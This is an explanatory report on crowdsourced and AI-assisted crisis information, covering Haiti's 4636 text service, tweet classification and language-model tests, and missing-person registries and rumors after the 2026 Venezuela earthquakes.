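The earthquake of January 12, 2010 killed more than 230,000 people in Haiti, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). It also knocked out the national emergency phone line, but most mobile towers were soon working again. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* reports that Haiti had 3.5 million mobile phones and 108,000 landlines. A free text-message number, 4636, was running four days after the earthquake, Nieman Lab reports, and radio stations announced it.

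About 2,000 volunteers who spoke Haitian Kreyòl or French, most of them Haitians living abroad, processed the texts. A web page showed each volunteer one message, with boxes for a translation and a category, and a map to click on. A chat room on the same site let them ask one another about street names and slang. The median message reached responders, translated and located, less than five minutes after it arrived. The US military was the main recipient. In all, the service handled 80,000 messages and produced about 45,000 separate, relevant reports.

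Robert Munro, a US-based language technologist, coordinated this work. According to his summary, *The first full report about Mission 4636*, paid workers inside Haiti did a quarter of the processing, and translation was the largest task.

The part that became famous, a public map run by students at Tufts University, near Boston, was much smaller. The students used Ushahidi, which activists had created two years earlier to record violence after Kenya's election. They mapped reports from the media and other sources from the day of the earthquake, and began adding translated 4636 messages in the second week. The map held 1,500 reports after two weeks and eventually more than 3,500. Munro estimates that only about 5 percent of the 4636 service's data passed through the software of international nonprofits.

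The Kreyòl speakers took a median of under five minutes to locate a message, including translation, while students working without them took more than four hours. But locations became more accurate when students refined the points that Kreyòl speakers had placed. This suggests dividing the work so that someone who knows the city finds the street and a second person checks the exact point on the map.

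Classification was less accurate. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Volunteered Geographic Information for Emergency Response*, Camponovo (2013) judged that volunteers had put about half of the map's messages in the wrong main category and almost three-quarters in the wrong subcategory. An earlier independent review of the same map estimated that 64 percent of the categories were right. The categories themselves probably explain part of this gap of roughly 14 points, because a message about both thirst and injuries has no single correct label.

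### What the Haiti effort achieved

The service's website credited it with helping to save hundreds of people and directing the first food, water and medicine to tens of thousands. Tim Large, a journalist who was in Port-au-Prince setting up an alert service on the same number, doubted these claims. In *What Good Is 'Crowd-Sourcing' When Everyone Needs Help?* (2012), he wrote that the efforts in American living rooms had no connection to the relief operation the United Nations was coordinating.

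People who saw the map disagreed just as strongly about its usefulness. Patrick Meier, Ushahidi's director of crisis mapping, recalled that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency called on the third day to urge the mappers to keep going, saying they were saving lives. Andrej Verity, a UN information manager who was working up to 20 hours a day, opened the map, saw "a bunch of red circles" and did not find it useful.

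Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011), in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, tried to answer the question for the first two weeks. Large quotes their admission that their findings on impact had "the weakest evidence base". They listed a handful of "possible" and "probable" cases in which people were rescued, taken to hospital or sent supplies. The evaluators had planned to work in Haiti as well as Boston but never made the trip, so they did not interview the people who had sent the texts, and their short list can't show that few people benefited.

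Large's deeper objection is that aid agencies deliver relief to whole districts, so a map of individual requests doesn't suit how they work. After such an earthquake nearly everyone needs water, and the maps showed the same requests everywhere. Munro had already answered a similar critic in *Evaluating crowdsourcing for humanitarian response* (2010), a post on his blog, Jungle Light Speed. He wrote that the responders had defined which messages they could act on, and that within two weeks they could handle more than were arriving.

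Both men can be right because they are describing different recipients. A UN planner needs totals for a district and can do little with one address, while a military unit with a helicopter can take fuel to a particular clinic. It is therefore important for volunteers to know who will receive their reports before they choose a format. Haiti's volunteers did best where they knew who the recipients were.

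Munro's numbers for lives saved are weak evidence. He says the volunteers knew of dozens, and responders assured them there were hundreds. He also estimates that processing the messages would have cost $200,000 to $300,000 if everyone had been paid, compared with about $1 million for the average successful rescue. That comparison favors the processing only if the messages brought help that would not have come otherwise, which is disputed.

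The opponents agree that unanswered appeals are a problem. Large remembers watching appeals arrive and knowing that few senders would get a reply. Munro recommends that volunteers not invite emergency calls, or ask for any information that nobody has the capacity to respond to. Meier replied on his blog, iRevolutions (2012), that humanitarian organizations had never been able to handle so many requests and that crowdsourcing was exposing this weakness. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who waits for an answer instead of walking to the next distribution point.

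### People and software after Typhoon Yolanda

After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in November 2013, volunteers sorted posts about it with MicroMappers, a set of web tools that split the job into tasks lasting a few seconds. A volunteer saw one tweet or photograph and clicked a button to say what it showed, such as a request for help or a damaged building. Several people saw each item, and the software accepted a label when enough of them agreed. If each volunteer is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time, but the labeling takes three times as much work.

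Within two days, people and software had gathered and processed nearly 230,000 tweets. About 800 of them, or one in 290, gave responders relevant information they could act on. If three people had each spent five seconds on every tweet, they would have needed a combined 960 hours or so, so it makes sense for software to remove reposts and obviously irrelevant tweets first.

Researchers in Qatar who worked on MicroMappers also built AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response). Volunteers click to label some posts, and the program finds patterns in the words and uses them to label the rest, giving each label a confidence score. It sends posts with low scores back to volunteers, whose answers improve the next version. This lets volunteers focus on difficult posts rather than repeated headlines.

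AIDR's developers tested it on tweets from an earthquake in Pakistan that same year. Given one informative and one uninformative tweet, the program rated the informative one higher about 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to rank tweets roughly, but not to discard most of them unread.

A system of this kind needs examples to start. At Yolanda's rate of one useful tweet in 290, volunteers choosing tweets at random would need to read about 29,000 to find 100 useful ones. A language model can start without examples, because a volunteer can describe the category in a sentence. But it still has to find the few real calls among all the other messages.

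### Rare calls and false alarms

When real calls for help are rare, a classifier can find most of them (high recall) and still be wrong about most of what it flags (low precision).

Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 1 percent of them, 1,000, are real rescue requests. A classifier with 90 percent recall flags 900 of these. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000 messages, which is 4,950. Of 5,850 flagged messages, only 900 are real, so its precision is about 15 percent. The result changes greatly with the share of real requests, even though the classifier stays the same:

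| Real requests in 100,000 messages | Real requests flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 350 (about Yolanda's rate) | 315 | 4,983 | 6% |

A precision of 15 percent is useful if volunteers read the flagged messages. At ten seconds each, this takes them 16 hours, compared with 278 hours for all 100,000 messages. The same precision is dangerous if rescuers send a boat for every flagged message, because more than five trips in six are wasted.

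The 100 missed requests are harder to deal with because they are scattered among 94,150 unflagged messages. A volunteer who reads a random 1,000 of those should expect to find about one, and will find none roughly a third of the time. A spot check that finds none is therefore weak evidence that no requests were missed.

A second classifier can recheck the flagged messages. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 real requests and about 248 false alarms, a precision of 77 percent, but it would raise the number of missed requests from 100 to 190. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different models often misclassify the same messages.

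Users can also move the cutoff. George Mason University's *2026 Venezuela Earthquake Recovery* describes a dashboard that sorts YouTube and Reddit content into requests for food, shelter, medical help and other needs. Users can choose to see only the high-confidence requests. Raising such a cutoff hides false alarms, but it also hides some real requests, and the user can't see which ones.

### Tests of language models

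Recent tests of these tasks mostly use HumAID, a collection of about 77,000 English tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. People sorted the tweets into ten categories, which lets researchers count a model's mistakes.

In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) tested seven small open models that run on a laptop without an internet connection. The smallest, Gemma2, found 82 percent of the tweets in the category for requests and urgent needs, but only 9 percent of the tweets it flagged belonged there. With about 1,650 such tweets in the collection, it would flag roughly 15,000 to find 1,350 of them. A volunteer who read only the flagged tweets would have four-fifths less to read but would miss about 300 requests.

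Qwen3 performed best overall of the seven. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 for reports of injured or dead people but 0.39 for urgent requests. Molek and colleagues could not explain the gap by the order of the categories or the length of their definitions. One likely reason is that the categories overlap, since an appeal for blankets could also belong in the much larger category for rescue, volunteering and donations.

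Examples make a language model much better at sorting messages into categories. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With only instructions, it put 42 percent of tweets in the right category. Adding a few examples to the instructions raised this to 64 percent. Training about 2 percent of its parameters on labeled tweets, a form of fine-tuning that needs only one consumer graphics card, raised it to 80 percent.

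That 80 percent probably overstates how well the method would work in a new disaster, because the training and test tweets came from the same disasters. Volunteers facing a new earthquake have no labeled tweets from it. They could use a model fine-tuned on older disasters, but someone has to prepare it between disasters. Overall accuracy also hides failures in rare categories. Only 358 of the tweets concerned missing or found people, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

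Han and colleagues then gave GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, tweets from the ten pairs of categories that their model most often confused. GPT-4 matched the human label for 22 percent of them, and for 3 percent in the case of "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian." A more capable model can't separate categories that were never clearly defined. Volunteers may gain more from choosing categories based on who will act on the messages, such as a water crew or a medical team, than from switching models.

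These models are small or old, and the leading ones at the end of 2026 are far more capable. Those would probably make fewer of the mistakes that come from misreading messages rather than from unclear labels. But most of them need a connection to a data center, and a volunteer in a city without internet may have only a laptop.

Cost is rarely the obstacle to processing messages with a language model. Munro's estimate for Haiti works out at $2.50 to $3.75 per message. If a hosted model used 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per message, including its instructions, and cost $1 per million tokens, it could process all 80,000 messages for $80. Even at ten times that price, volunteers could afford to run every message through twice and spend their own time on places, slang and doubtful cases.

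#### Ranking by detail

Molek and colleagues also had the models score each tweet on how much a responder could learn from it. A tweet earned one point for each question it answered. For an urgent request, the six questions covered where people need help, what kind of incident caused the need, any hazards, how to get in, what people need and how many need it.

About 90 percent of the urgent requests earned two points or fewer, and none earned more than four. Better sorting can't fix this because the requests lack the necessary details. Where volunteers can reply, texting back "Which street? How many people?" may improve a report more than any classifier.

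One model, Gemma3, found 16 of the 18 requests that scored four points while passing on 97 of 1,651 messages, so a reader would have 94 percent less to read. The reference scores came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which agreed with one of the researchers on 356 of 360 answers in a check of 60 tweets. However, the scores measure detail rather than urgency. "Trapped, 14 Palm Street" earns perhaps one or two points, while a press officer's careful account of a shelter's needs may earn four. Molek and colleagues say that a working system should weight the questions unequally, because responders may be unable to act without a location.

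### Translation and urgency in other languages

HumAID is in English, but many disasters strike people who speak other languages. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four open systems on Covid texts in 30 languages. They scored each translation out of 100 by how closely its wording matched a human translation. By their rule of thumb, translations scoring above 35 are usually understandable, and those above 40 are more suitable for following a crisis.

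NLLB-200, which Meta built for translation, performed best on average, scoring 41 into English and 32 out of it. For Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, its scores were 33 and 17. Llama 3.2, a very small general-purpose model, averaged 14 into English and 7 out of it. If this pattern holds, volunteers can rely on software more for reading messages than for answering them. However, scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, which may explain part of the gap between the two directions.

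Some results look like faults in the test. NLLB-200 scored 14 when translating from Latin American Spanish, which has abundant training text, and 55 from Kurmanji Kurdish, which has little. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than any single language's score. Real messages are also likely to be harder to translate than the test texts, which were mostly edited prose, because frightened people misspell words and leave others out.

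The same researchers tested whether a model judges urgency consistently across languages. They wrote 100 disaster scenarios with an AI model's help and used software to translate them. Llama 3.2 rated a major gas leak in a residential area "critical" in English and Indonesian, "medium" in Chinese, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It gave a usable answer to at least 80 percent of the scenarios in only 14 of 30 languages.

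Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, also labeled the scenarios. Their mix of labels was similar whichever language they read. The panel was tiny, and bad translations may have caused some of the model's errors. The result is a serious reason for caution about small models, though it is weak evidence about how the best models perform.

Any team can test in an afternoon whether its model labels urgency the same way in English and in the local language. A native speaker translates 20 English messages of known urgency into the local language, and the team runs both versions through its model. If the two sets of labels don't match, the team can translate everything into English before ranking it. A mistranslated "immediately" can still move a message down the list, so someone who speaks the language should read a sample of the originals.

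### People who send nothing

Every step so far depends on someone being able to send a message. In Haiti, 83 percent of men had a mobile phone, compared with 67 percent of women. Some people with phones had no power or credit, and other people did not hear the radio announcements or had nobody to help them write.

Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in October 2012, is the best-known example of the resulting bias. People posted more than 20 million tweets about it, and the largest number came from Manhattan. Few came from Breezy Point, Coney Island and Rockaway, where the storm did much more damage and phones ran out of battery during power cuts. A map of damage based on tweet counts would have wrongly shown Manhattan as the worst-hit area.

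Crawford and Finn (2015), in *The limits of crisis data*, argue that social media posts give a partial view of a disaster. The people who post are not typical of those affected, and some accounts are automated. Researchers also tend to collect posts for only a few days around the event, so they miss the poverty that preceded it and the months of rebuilding. They add that many people who post for their friends never agreed to appear in a disaster database.

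A more encouraging study of Sandy, *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* (Kryvasheyeu et al., 2016), divided the number of storm-related tweets in each area by its population. Areas with more tweets per resident tended to have more damage per resident. Much of Manhattan's lead in raw counts therefore reflects how many people live and tweet there, and dividing by population removes some of it. But even if the correlation holds across many areas, a few may produce hardly any tweets, and those few may need help most.

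A dispute about Haiti raised the same issue. According to iRevolutions, a European Commission study found that text messages clustered where buildings were damaged. Statisticians at Benetech, an American nonprofit, replied that messages cluster wherever there are buildings, damaged or not, because that is where people live. Once they accounted for this, the messages were no longer useful for identifying where the damage was severe.

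Language models can include some people whom earlier systems left out. Software that uses them is more likely to interpret a message correctly when it is in a minority language, badly spelled or spoken. A relative abroad can report in one language and a volunteer can read the report in another. The gain is smallest in the languages that models handle worst, and a ranking that favors detailed reports puts people who write little at a disadvantage.

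Models don't help people who can't send a message. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 residents and equal needs, but 80 percent of residents have a working phone in the first and only 10 percent in the second. If one phone owner in twenty asks for help, the first district sends 400 messages and the second sends 50. A system that recognizes 80 percent of these messages finds 320 from the first district and 40 from the second. A perfect system finds all of them, but the first district still has eight times as many reports as the second, and the gap between them grows from 280 reports to 350.

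Volunteers can show where reports are missing by listing every district with its population and number of reports, including districts with none. If people in a district normally post a lot and have gone quiet, it is worth calling a local clinic or radio station, or asking somebody who can get there to visit.

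## Missing-person registries

A missing-person case needs two messages, unlike a request for water, which needs only one. One message comes from somebody looking for the person and the other from somebody who knows where that person is, and the two writers have usually never met. A person or a program has to notice that both messages are about the same individual. Then a volunteer has to check the match, tell the family and close the entry. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, tens of thousands of reports came in, but many entries seem never to have been closed, which is one reason nobody knows how many people are missing.

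### From a report to a closed entry

The relative's report usually gives a name, an age, a photo, a last known location and a phone number. The other record can come from a hospital, a shelter, a neighbor or the missing person. Venezuelan hospitals struggled to produce it. *Venezuela earthquakes reveal a child protection system unprepared for disaster* (González and de Freitas, 2026) describes how staff at one Caracas hospital photographed rescued children. If a child could speak, staff asked for the child's and parents' names and wrote them on the child's arm in permanent marker. At another hospital, a few posters linked to the health ministry's patient database. An intensive care doctor there knew of an unaccompanied teenage girl whose name was not in the database. Her family could have searched it and wrongly concluded that she wasn't in a hospital.

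Matching missing-person reports to hospital records is hard. A sister might report "José Luis Rodríguez, 54, Caraballeda" and a nurse might write "Jose Rodrigues, about 50, from the coast". Software can ignore accents, treat z and s as the same letter, allow a few years' difference in age, and score the pair. A language model can also link Caraballeda to "the coast". But 30,000 reports and 20,000 hospital records make 600 million possible pairs, so software that wrongly links one pair in a million produces 600 false links. Comparing only records with similar ages reduces the number of pairs but misses people whose age somebody guessed badly.

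After an earthquake in Venezuela, volunteers did much of this work by reading. ThePrint's *Venezuelans use WhatsApp to trace the missing after devastating earthquake* (2026) describes a group of more than 900 people who exchanged photos, hospital lists and voice notes from rescue sites. Jeffrey Ramos, a Venezuelan in Chile, joined because an acquaintance was looking for her family. He and others found that all four relatives had died when their apartment building collapsed. He estimates that he has since helped identify at least ten victims.

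A probable match may be wrong, so it is better to check with the hospital before telephoning the family. Carmen Flores was looking for her eight-year-old grandson when someone claimed in a WhatsApp group voice message that he was safe in a Caracas park, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Where Are the Lost Kids of the Earthquakes?* (2026). He was not there, and she learned later that day that he was staying with acquaintances.

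Closing a missing-person entry is the last step and the least rewarding. A woman whose son calls her has no reason to go back to the website. If the site lets any visitor close an entry, a prankster or a mistaken neighbor can make people stop looking for someone who is still missing.

Some cases have no clear status. AP's *Months after Venezuela earthquakes, a family refuses to give up search* (2026) follows the relatives of 18-year-old Andrés Molina. They recovered the bodies of his mother and brother from their building but found no trace of him. Neighbors said they had seen him wandering with a head injury. Callers said he was at a golf course, a park and a restaurant. In August police said they had seen him collecting scrap, but whenever the family arrived at a reported location, he wasn't there.

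### What volunteers worked out after Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, volunteers in the PeopleFinder project copied posts from many message boards by hand into one searchable database. In early September some of them drafted the People Finder Interchange Format (PFIF), which lets registries exchange records.

The format suits a case like Andrés Molina's because news about a person goes into separate notes. These notes can contradict each other, and a reader can see who wrote each one and when. In later versions, each note can carry a status showing that its writer is seeking information, is the missing person, or has reason to believe that the person is alive, missing or dead. A note can also link two records as probable duplicates. If the link is wrong, a volunteer can undo it, which is impossible after somebody deletes one of the records.

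After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Google's Person Finder, which used the People Finder Interchange Format, held more than 600,000 records. People in shelters photographed the lists of names on the walls, and volunteers typed the names in. A language model could now do most of that typing.

### How many people are missing in Venezuela?

Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela, the site that Jorge Bastidas and his team built, listed more than 40,000 missing people within a day, according to La Verdad's *Reportan más de 40.000 desaparecidos en plataforma digital tras terremotos* (2026). On June 26, *Venezuelans take search for the missing into their own hands* (2026), an AP story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, put "more than 51,000 missing" in its opening paragraph, beside the death toll. Further down, it explained that the number probably included people with no phone signal and people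 whom several relatives had reported separately.

Such cautions are easily left out. Zol FM reported that Tom Fletcher, the United Nations aid chief, told an interviewer that "there are more than 50,000 people missing". On June 28, Euronews stated a larger number as fact in the headline *More than 68,000 people still missing in Venezuela after earthquakes* (2026).

The government's own figure, from June 25, was 157. It had not changed by November 24, according to Runrun.es' *Cinco meses de los terremotos* (2026), although the foreign ministries of Chile, Spain, Italy and Portugal had together reported at least 305 missing people. Other estimates fell between these extremes. Those in the table come from three news articles: eNCA's *Venezuela unable to tally missing from cataclysmic quakes* (2026), La Verdad's *Provea exige al gobierno interino un registro público y actualizado* (2026) and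 Runrun.es' *Casi 40 días sin datos* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | When (2026) | Missing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of La Guaira, the worst-hit state, from a register of residents | late July | 1,338 | eNCA |
| The same governor, from relatives' reports | August 4 | 1,579 | La Verdad |
| Implied by the National Assembly president's figures | June 30 | about 9,000 | eNCA |
| A diplomatic source | early August | "around 10,000 or more" | eNCA |
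| Venezuela te Busca | early August | 17,790 | eNCA |
| Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela | late August | 29,527 | La Verdad |
| Venezuela Reporta | late September | 41,354 | Runrun.es |

The volunteer sites' counts of people still missing differ mainly because the sites closed entries at different rates. In early August, Venezuela te Busca had 44,274 people reported missing in all, and Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela had 44,418, a difference of 144. But the first site had closed about 60 percent of its entries and the second about 34 percent, so their counts of people still missing differed by more than 11,700. Venezuela te Busca may have been better at learning who was safe, or more willing to accept a stranger's word for it.

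Closures on Bastidas's site also seem to have stopped. Around July 1 it listed 40,738 people still without contact, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Terremotos en Venezuela* (2026). A month after the earthquakes the number had fallen to about 29,500, Zol FM reported. It then barely changed, rising slightly to 29,527 by late August. The official death toll rose by 384 over three weeks in August. Some of those 384 were almost certainly on the site, but if anyone closed their entries, new reports offset the closures.

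Linda Hornisberger, who heads a Swiss search-and-rescue association, drew a much grimmer conclusion from the numbers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the true death toll of Venezuela's quakes is so hard* (2026), a New York Times article from June 30, she argued that survivors would have managed to get in touch, even though contact was difficult. "We must assume most to be dead," she said. She was probably wrong about most of the people on the lists. Venezuela te Busca had closed about 26,500 entries by early August, when the official death toll was 6,125. Even if every death accounted for one closed entry, about 20,000 would remain. Unless most of those were duplicates or mistakes, most were for people who had turned up alive.

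Registries can also undercount the missing. A family that died together may have had nobody left to file a report, and some relatives never heard of the sites.

#### The official figures

The official death toll was not a reliable measure either. A forensic pathologist at a makeshift morgue in La Guaira told Saltman, Soares and colleagues that the toll a week after the earthquakes was "not even a third of what is actually there" (*As Venezuelan morgues fill and the death toll slowly rises, questions remain*). David Smilde, a sociologist who studies Venezuela, was less sure that the government was hiding deaths, since a high number would help it attract foreign aid. Rafael Uzcátegui, director of the Venezuelan think tank Laboratorio de Paz, pointed to inefficiency and cronyism, but added that the government knew a high toll could damage it.

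Part of the gap can be explained without deceit, because the toll counted recovered bodies and hundreds of collapsed buildings still had people under them. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico's official toll stayed at 64 for months before the authorities raised it to 2,975.

The government's own figures suggest its count of the missing was far too low. The National Assembly president, Jorge Rodríguez, said that about 30,000 people had been in the disaster zone and that 19,000 had escaped or been rescued. Subtracting the 6,509 deaths confirmed by August 24 leaves about 4,500 people unaccounted for, three times the governor's figure. That number would be higher if some of the dead were outside the zone. However, the 30,000 is a guess, because Venezuela has had no census since 2011.

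#### Has anyone reconciled the lists?

The counts still differed in late November. Provea, a Venezuelan human rights organization, had asked the state in August for a single public register of the missing. Instead, the government had stopped updating the death toll as well, which had stood at 6,509 for three months while citizens' teams were still digging bodies out of the rubble. The interior ministry did announce that it would identify victims by comparing genetic profiles, according to Zol FM. Volunteer sites could close an entry after each identification, but only if somebody gives them the name.

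Volunteers could do part of the job without the state by calling everyone who filed a report. Five-minute calls for all 29,527 entries would take about 2,460 hours, or about 25 hours each for a hundred volunteers. An automatic message asking "Have you heard from him?" would take less of the volunteers' time. One obstacle is that families have had good reason to distrust unexpected calls about missing relatives.

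### Can two lists give the true total?

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many people are absent from both of two incomplete lists. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose that after duplicates are removed, one registry has 30,000 people, another has 20,000, and 12,000 are on both. The first registry then contains 60 percent of the people on the second. If it also contains 60 percent of everyone, the total is 30,000 divided by 0.6, or 50,000. The two registries contain 38,000 different people, so an estimated 12,000 are on neither. The general formula for the total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of people on both.

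The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is very unlikely here. A family with a good connection and relatives abroad will post everywhere, while a family with neither may post nowhere. This makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate too low.

Sites also copy each other's records. Suppose the second site has 6,000 of the 12,000 shared entries only because it imported them from the first. Without them, the second list has 14,000 people and the overlap is 6,000, so the same formula gives 70,000. This may have happened in Venezuela, where builders forwarded reports to one another and Bastidas's site let partners request its data automatically.

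Other errors push the estimate up. If different spellings cause the software to miss 4,000 of the 12,000 people on both lists, the measured overlap falls to 8,000 and the estimate rises to 75,000. The estimate also rises if families use only one of the sites. The lists also have to describe the same moment, because people who are found alive drop out of one list sooner than the other.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of this dependence, but they cannot calculate the number of victims from the result. Even a perfect estimate would count everyone whom somebody might report missing, including people who are safe but can't be reached because their phone battery is dead.

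### Searching by face

An unconscious patient can't give a name, and a frightened child may not be able to either. González and de Freitas describe a family looking for 13-year-old twins. One of the twins is autistic, and the family fears he could not tell a rescuer who he is. A photograph could help in such cases. Fernández and Hernández report that Bastidas's site used face recognition software donated by a Mexican company, Lab-Co. Other Venezuelan platforms used similar technology, according to WLRN's *Venezuelans apply the social media savvy that pushed democracy in 2024* (2026).

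Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template. Two photos of the same person give similar templates. The software compares a new photo's template with every template on file and shows the faces that are similar enough to pass a cutoff. Suppose there are 30,000 faces on file and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. Each search then brings up 30,000 / 10,000 = 3 wrong candidates on average. If the errors are independent, about 95 percent of searches for a person who isn't on file will still show at least one face.

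Suppose a hospital network searches for 2,000 unidentified patients, half of them on file, and the software finds 90 percent of those. Reviewers get 900 correct candidates and about 6,000 wrong ones, so 13 percent are right. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 230 hours. A stricter cutoff, with one false match per million comparisons, would leave only about 60 wrong candidates, but the software might then find 70 percent of the people on file and miss another 200. The people it misses will often have faces that are bruised, swollen or covered in dust.

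Real searches are probably harder than this. False matches are more common between people of the same age, sex and ancestry, especially relatives, and an earthquake can leave three brothers missing from one apartment.

A reviewer therefore has to treat the software's candidates as leads. Comparing two photos isn't enough, because people are bad at matching strangers' faces. The reviewer should check the patient's age and where rescuers found them, then ask the hospital about a detail missing from the software's data, such as a scar or a dental brace. If these details fit, a second person should check the match before anybody calls the family. Showing a grandmother all three wrong faces would leave the judgment to someone who badly wants one of them to be right.

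Keeping one identifying detail out of a missing person's public entry helps volunteers check claims that the person has been found. If a caller says he has found a missing boy, for example, a volunteer can ask which knee has the scar, which someone who has only read the entry won't know.

### What strangers can do with the data

A criminal can use an open registry to learn who is desperate, who they are looking for and how to reach them. Someone who reads that a man is missing can call his wife, claim to be holding him or to have paid his hospital bill, and ask for money. Caracas Chronicles reports that Venezuela's child protection institute, IDENNA, warned on June 30 about callers who used its name to offer children for care or ask for donations. It is unclear from the warning whether the callers took phone numbers from registries, took them from flyers or dialed at random.

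A stranger could use a child's name, photo and parents' names to pose as a relative. The child rights organization Cecodap said there was no proof that large numbers of children had been abandoned or separated from their families, despite rumors of mass kidnappings after the earthquakes. Hospital staff still had firm orders to release a child only to someone who could document a family tie. The rule was sensible, but it must have delayed some parents whose papers were under the rubble.

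The state could also misuse a registry. Registries contain current phone numbers and the names of relatives in exile, which a government might otherwise find hard to collect. Amnesty International (2025) concluded that Venezuelan authorities had used enforced disappearance as part of a policy of repressing dissidents, and described 15 people who had disappeared since the 2024 election. The United States removed President Maduro in January 2026, but his vice president took over. After the earthquakes, 17.4 percent of communities surveyed by the free-expression group Espacio Público (2026) reported that officials had made threats, such as threatening to withdraw food parcels, to stop people from photographing collapsed buildings. None of this shows that officials have used registry data against anyone.

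Photos of faces pose a longer-lasting risk because people can't change their faces. Silicon Canals warns that a photo uploaded to find a grandmother could later be used to train an AI system or end up in a policing tool. The person in the photo usually had no say, since a relative or neighbor uploaded it. The article also suggests that whoever attacked Bastidas's site now has a list of targets. That claim is too strong, because an attack can take a site offline without giving the attacker any data.

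#### The case for openness

The builders had good reasons to make their sites open. People on damaged networks may give up if they have to create an account first. A nurse or neighbor can recognize a face only if the site lets them see it. 24 Horas' *Se actualiza en línea* (2026) describes a site where anyone could search by name and place and browse resolved cases. This openness also lets people correct one another's mistakes.

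IDENNA's closed system protects children far better than a public gallery does, but it has drawbacks that an open registry avoids. When reporters from the Caracas Chronicles investigation wrote to its WhatsApp number, they received a questionnaire with 17 fields, and an official said that only relatives and close contacts could get information. A neighbor who vaguely remembers a boy from a shelter can't browse the system, and no outsider could learn how many children it held or whether it was reuniting them with anyone.

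Bastidas's team added protections against automated programs, and volunteer auditors joined the project, according to the summary of Revkin's interview. These measures help against fake entries and mass copying but do little against a criminal who patiently reads the page as an ordinary visitor.

A registry can expose less personal information and stay easy to use. It can publish a missing person's photo, age and neighborhood, and forward messages to the family without showing their phone number. It can withhold any information about where an unaccompanied child is now, and show face matches only to trained reviewers. A language model can add these protections to a simple registry in about an hour, so there is little reason to publish families' phone numbers.

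### Who keeps the records

Little is known about what will happen to the Venezuelan data. Bastidas's team said in July that it would keep the site available for the first few months and for future disasters, but Silicon Canals described future custody of the data as unresolved. Somos Acompañamiento, which combined missing-person reports with hospital lists, reportedly had more than 84,000 registrations. The entrepreneur who built Venezuela Reporta asked Saltman and colleagues not to publish his name because he feared government retaliation. Without his name, families who gave him their details may not know whom to ask to remove them.

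The Red Cross offers an established alternative to volunteer-run registries. It runs its own tracing website, Family Links, under a published privacy policy that commits the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to using people's information for a humanitarian service. In January 2022 the organization disclosed that hackers had broken into servers with data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families. But it was able to find the breach, announce it and try to warn those affected, which a volunteer team might not manage after its members have returned to their regular jobs.

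Deleting everything would best protect privacy, and data-protection law in many countries would favor it once the search is over. But in Venezuela it would destroy one of the few records of the people families reported missing, while the official count remains at 157. Relatives may need that record for a death certificate, an inheritance or a court case.

Different kinds of data can be handled differently. Face templates are useful only for searching, so the team and Lab-Co could delete them as soon as searches stop. Phone numbers can be deleted when a case closes. The names and dates in open cases could go to a custodian outside the country, with the consent of the relatives who filed them. Each partner that has already received a copy makes all this harder, because deleting the original does not delete the copies.

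## How rumors spread and what generated content changes

Because the Venezuelan government did not update its count of the missing, people who wanted to know more had to ask one another. Some of what they heard was wrong, such as the voice message about Carmen Flores's grandson. That message was a rumor, an unverified claim, whether true or false, that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain event.

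Many researchers start from the work of the American sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who described rumor as collective problem-solving in *Improvised News* (1966). When people face a danger they don't understand and want more news than the usual channels supply, they pool what they have seen and heard, suggest explanations and argue about them.

If he was right, rumors should multiply while officials stay silent and fade once a trusted source answers the question people are asking. Hourly statements about road closures would do nothing to slow a rumor about a dam. Where people distrust the government, as many Venezuelans do, even frequent official statements would add little to the supply of news.

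During a hostage crisis in Sydney in December 2014, Twitter users claimed that federal police were carrying out searches in the suburb of Lakemba. The University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016) reports that 38 percent of 1,279 related tweets affirmed the claim and 57 percent denied it. Nearly all the affirming tweets came in the first 80 minutes, and most of them stemmed from five accounts. Then the police posted a single tweet calling the reports incorrect. Related tweets rose to one per second, 90 percent of them copies of the police tweet, and the claim never spread widely again. Much of the skepticism in the final totals therefore came from users repeating the police.

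*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a kidnapping in which officials imposed an information blackout and refuted no rumors during the operation. One false rumor gained credibility because its wording resembled a release from the military spokesperson. In the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, by contrast, people checked claims against what they could see. These are only a few cases, and they differ in many ways besides how much officials said.

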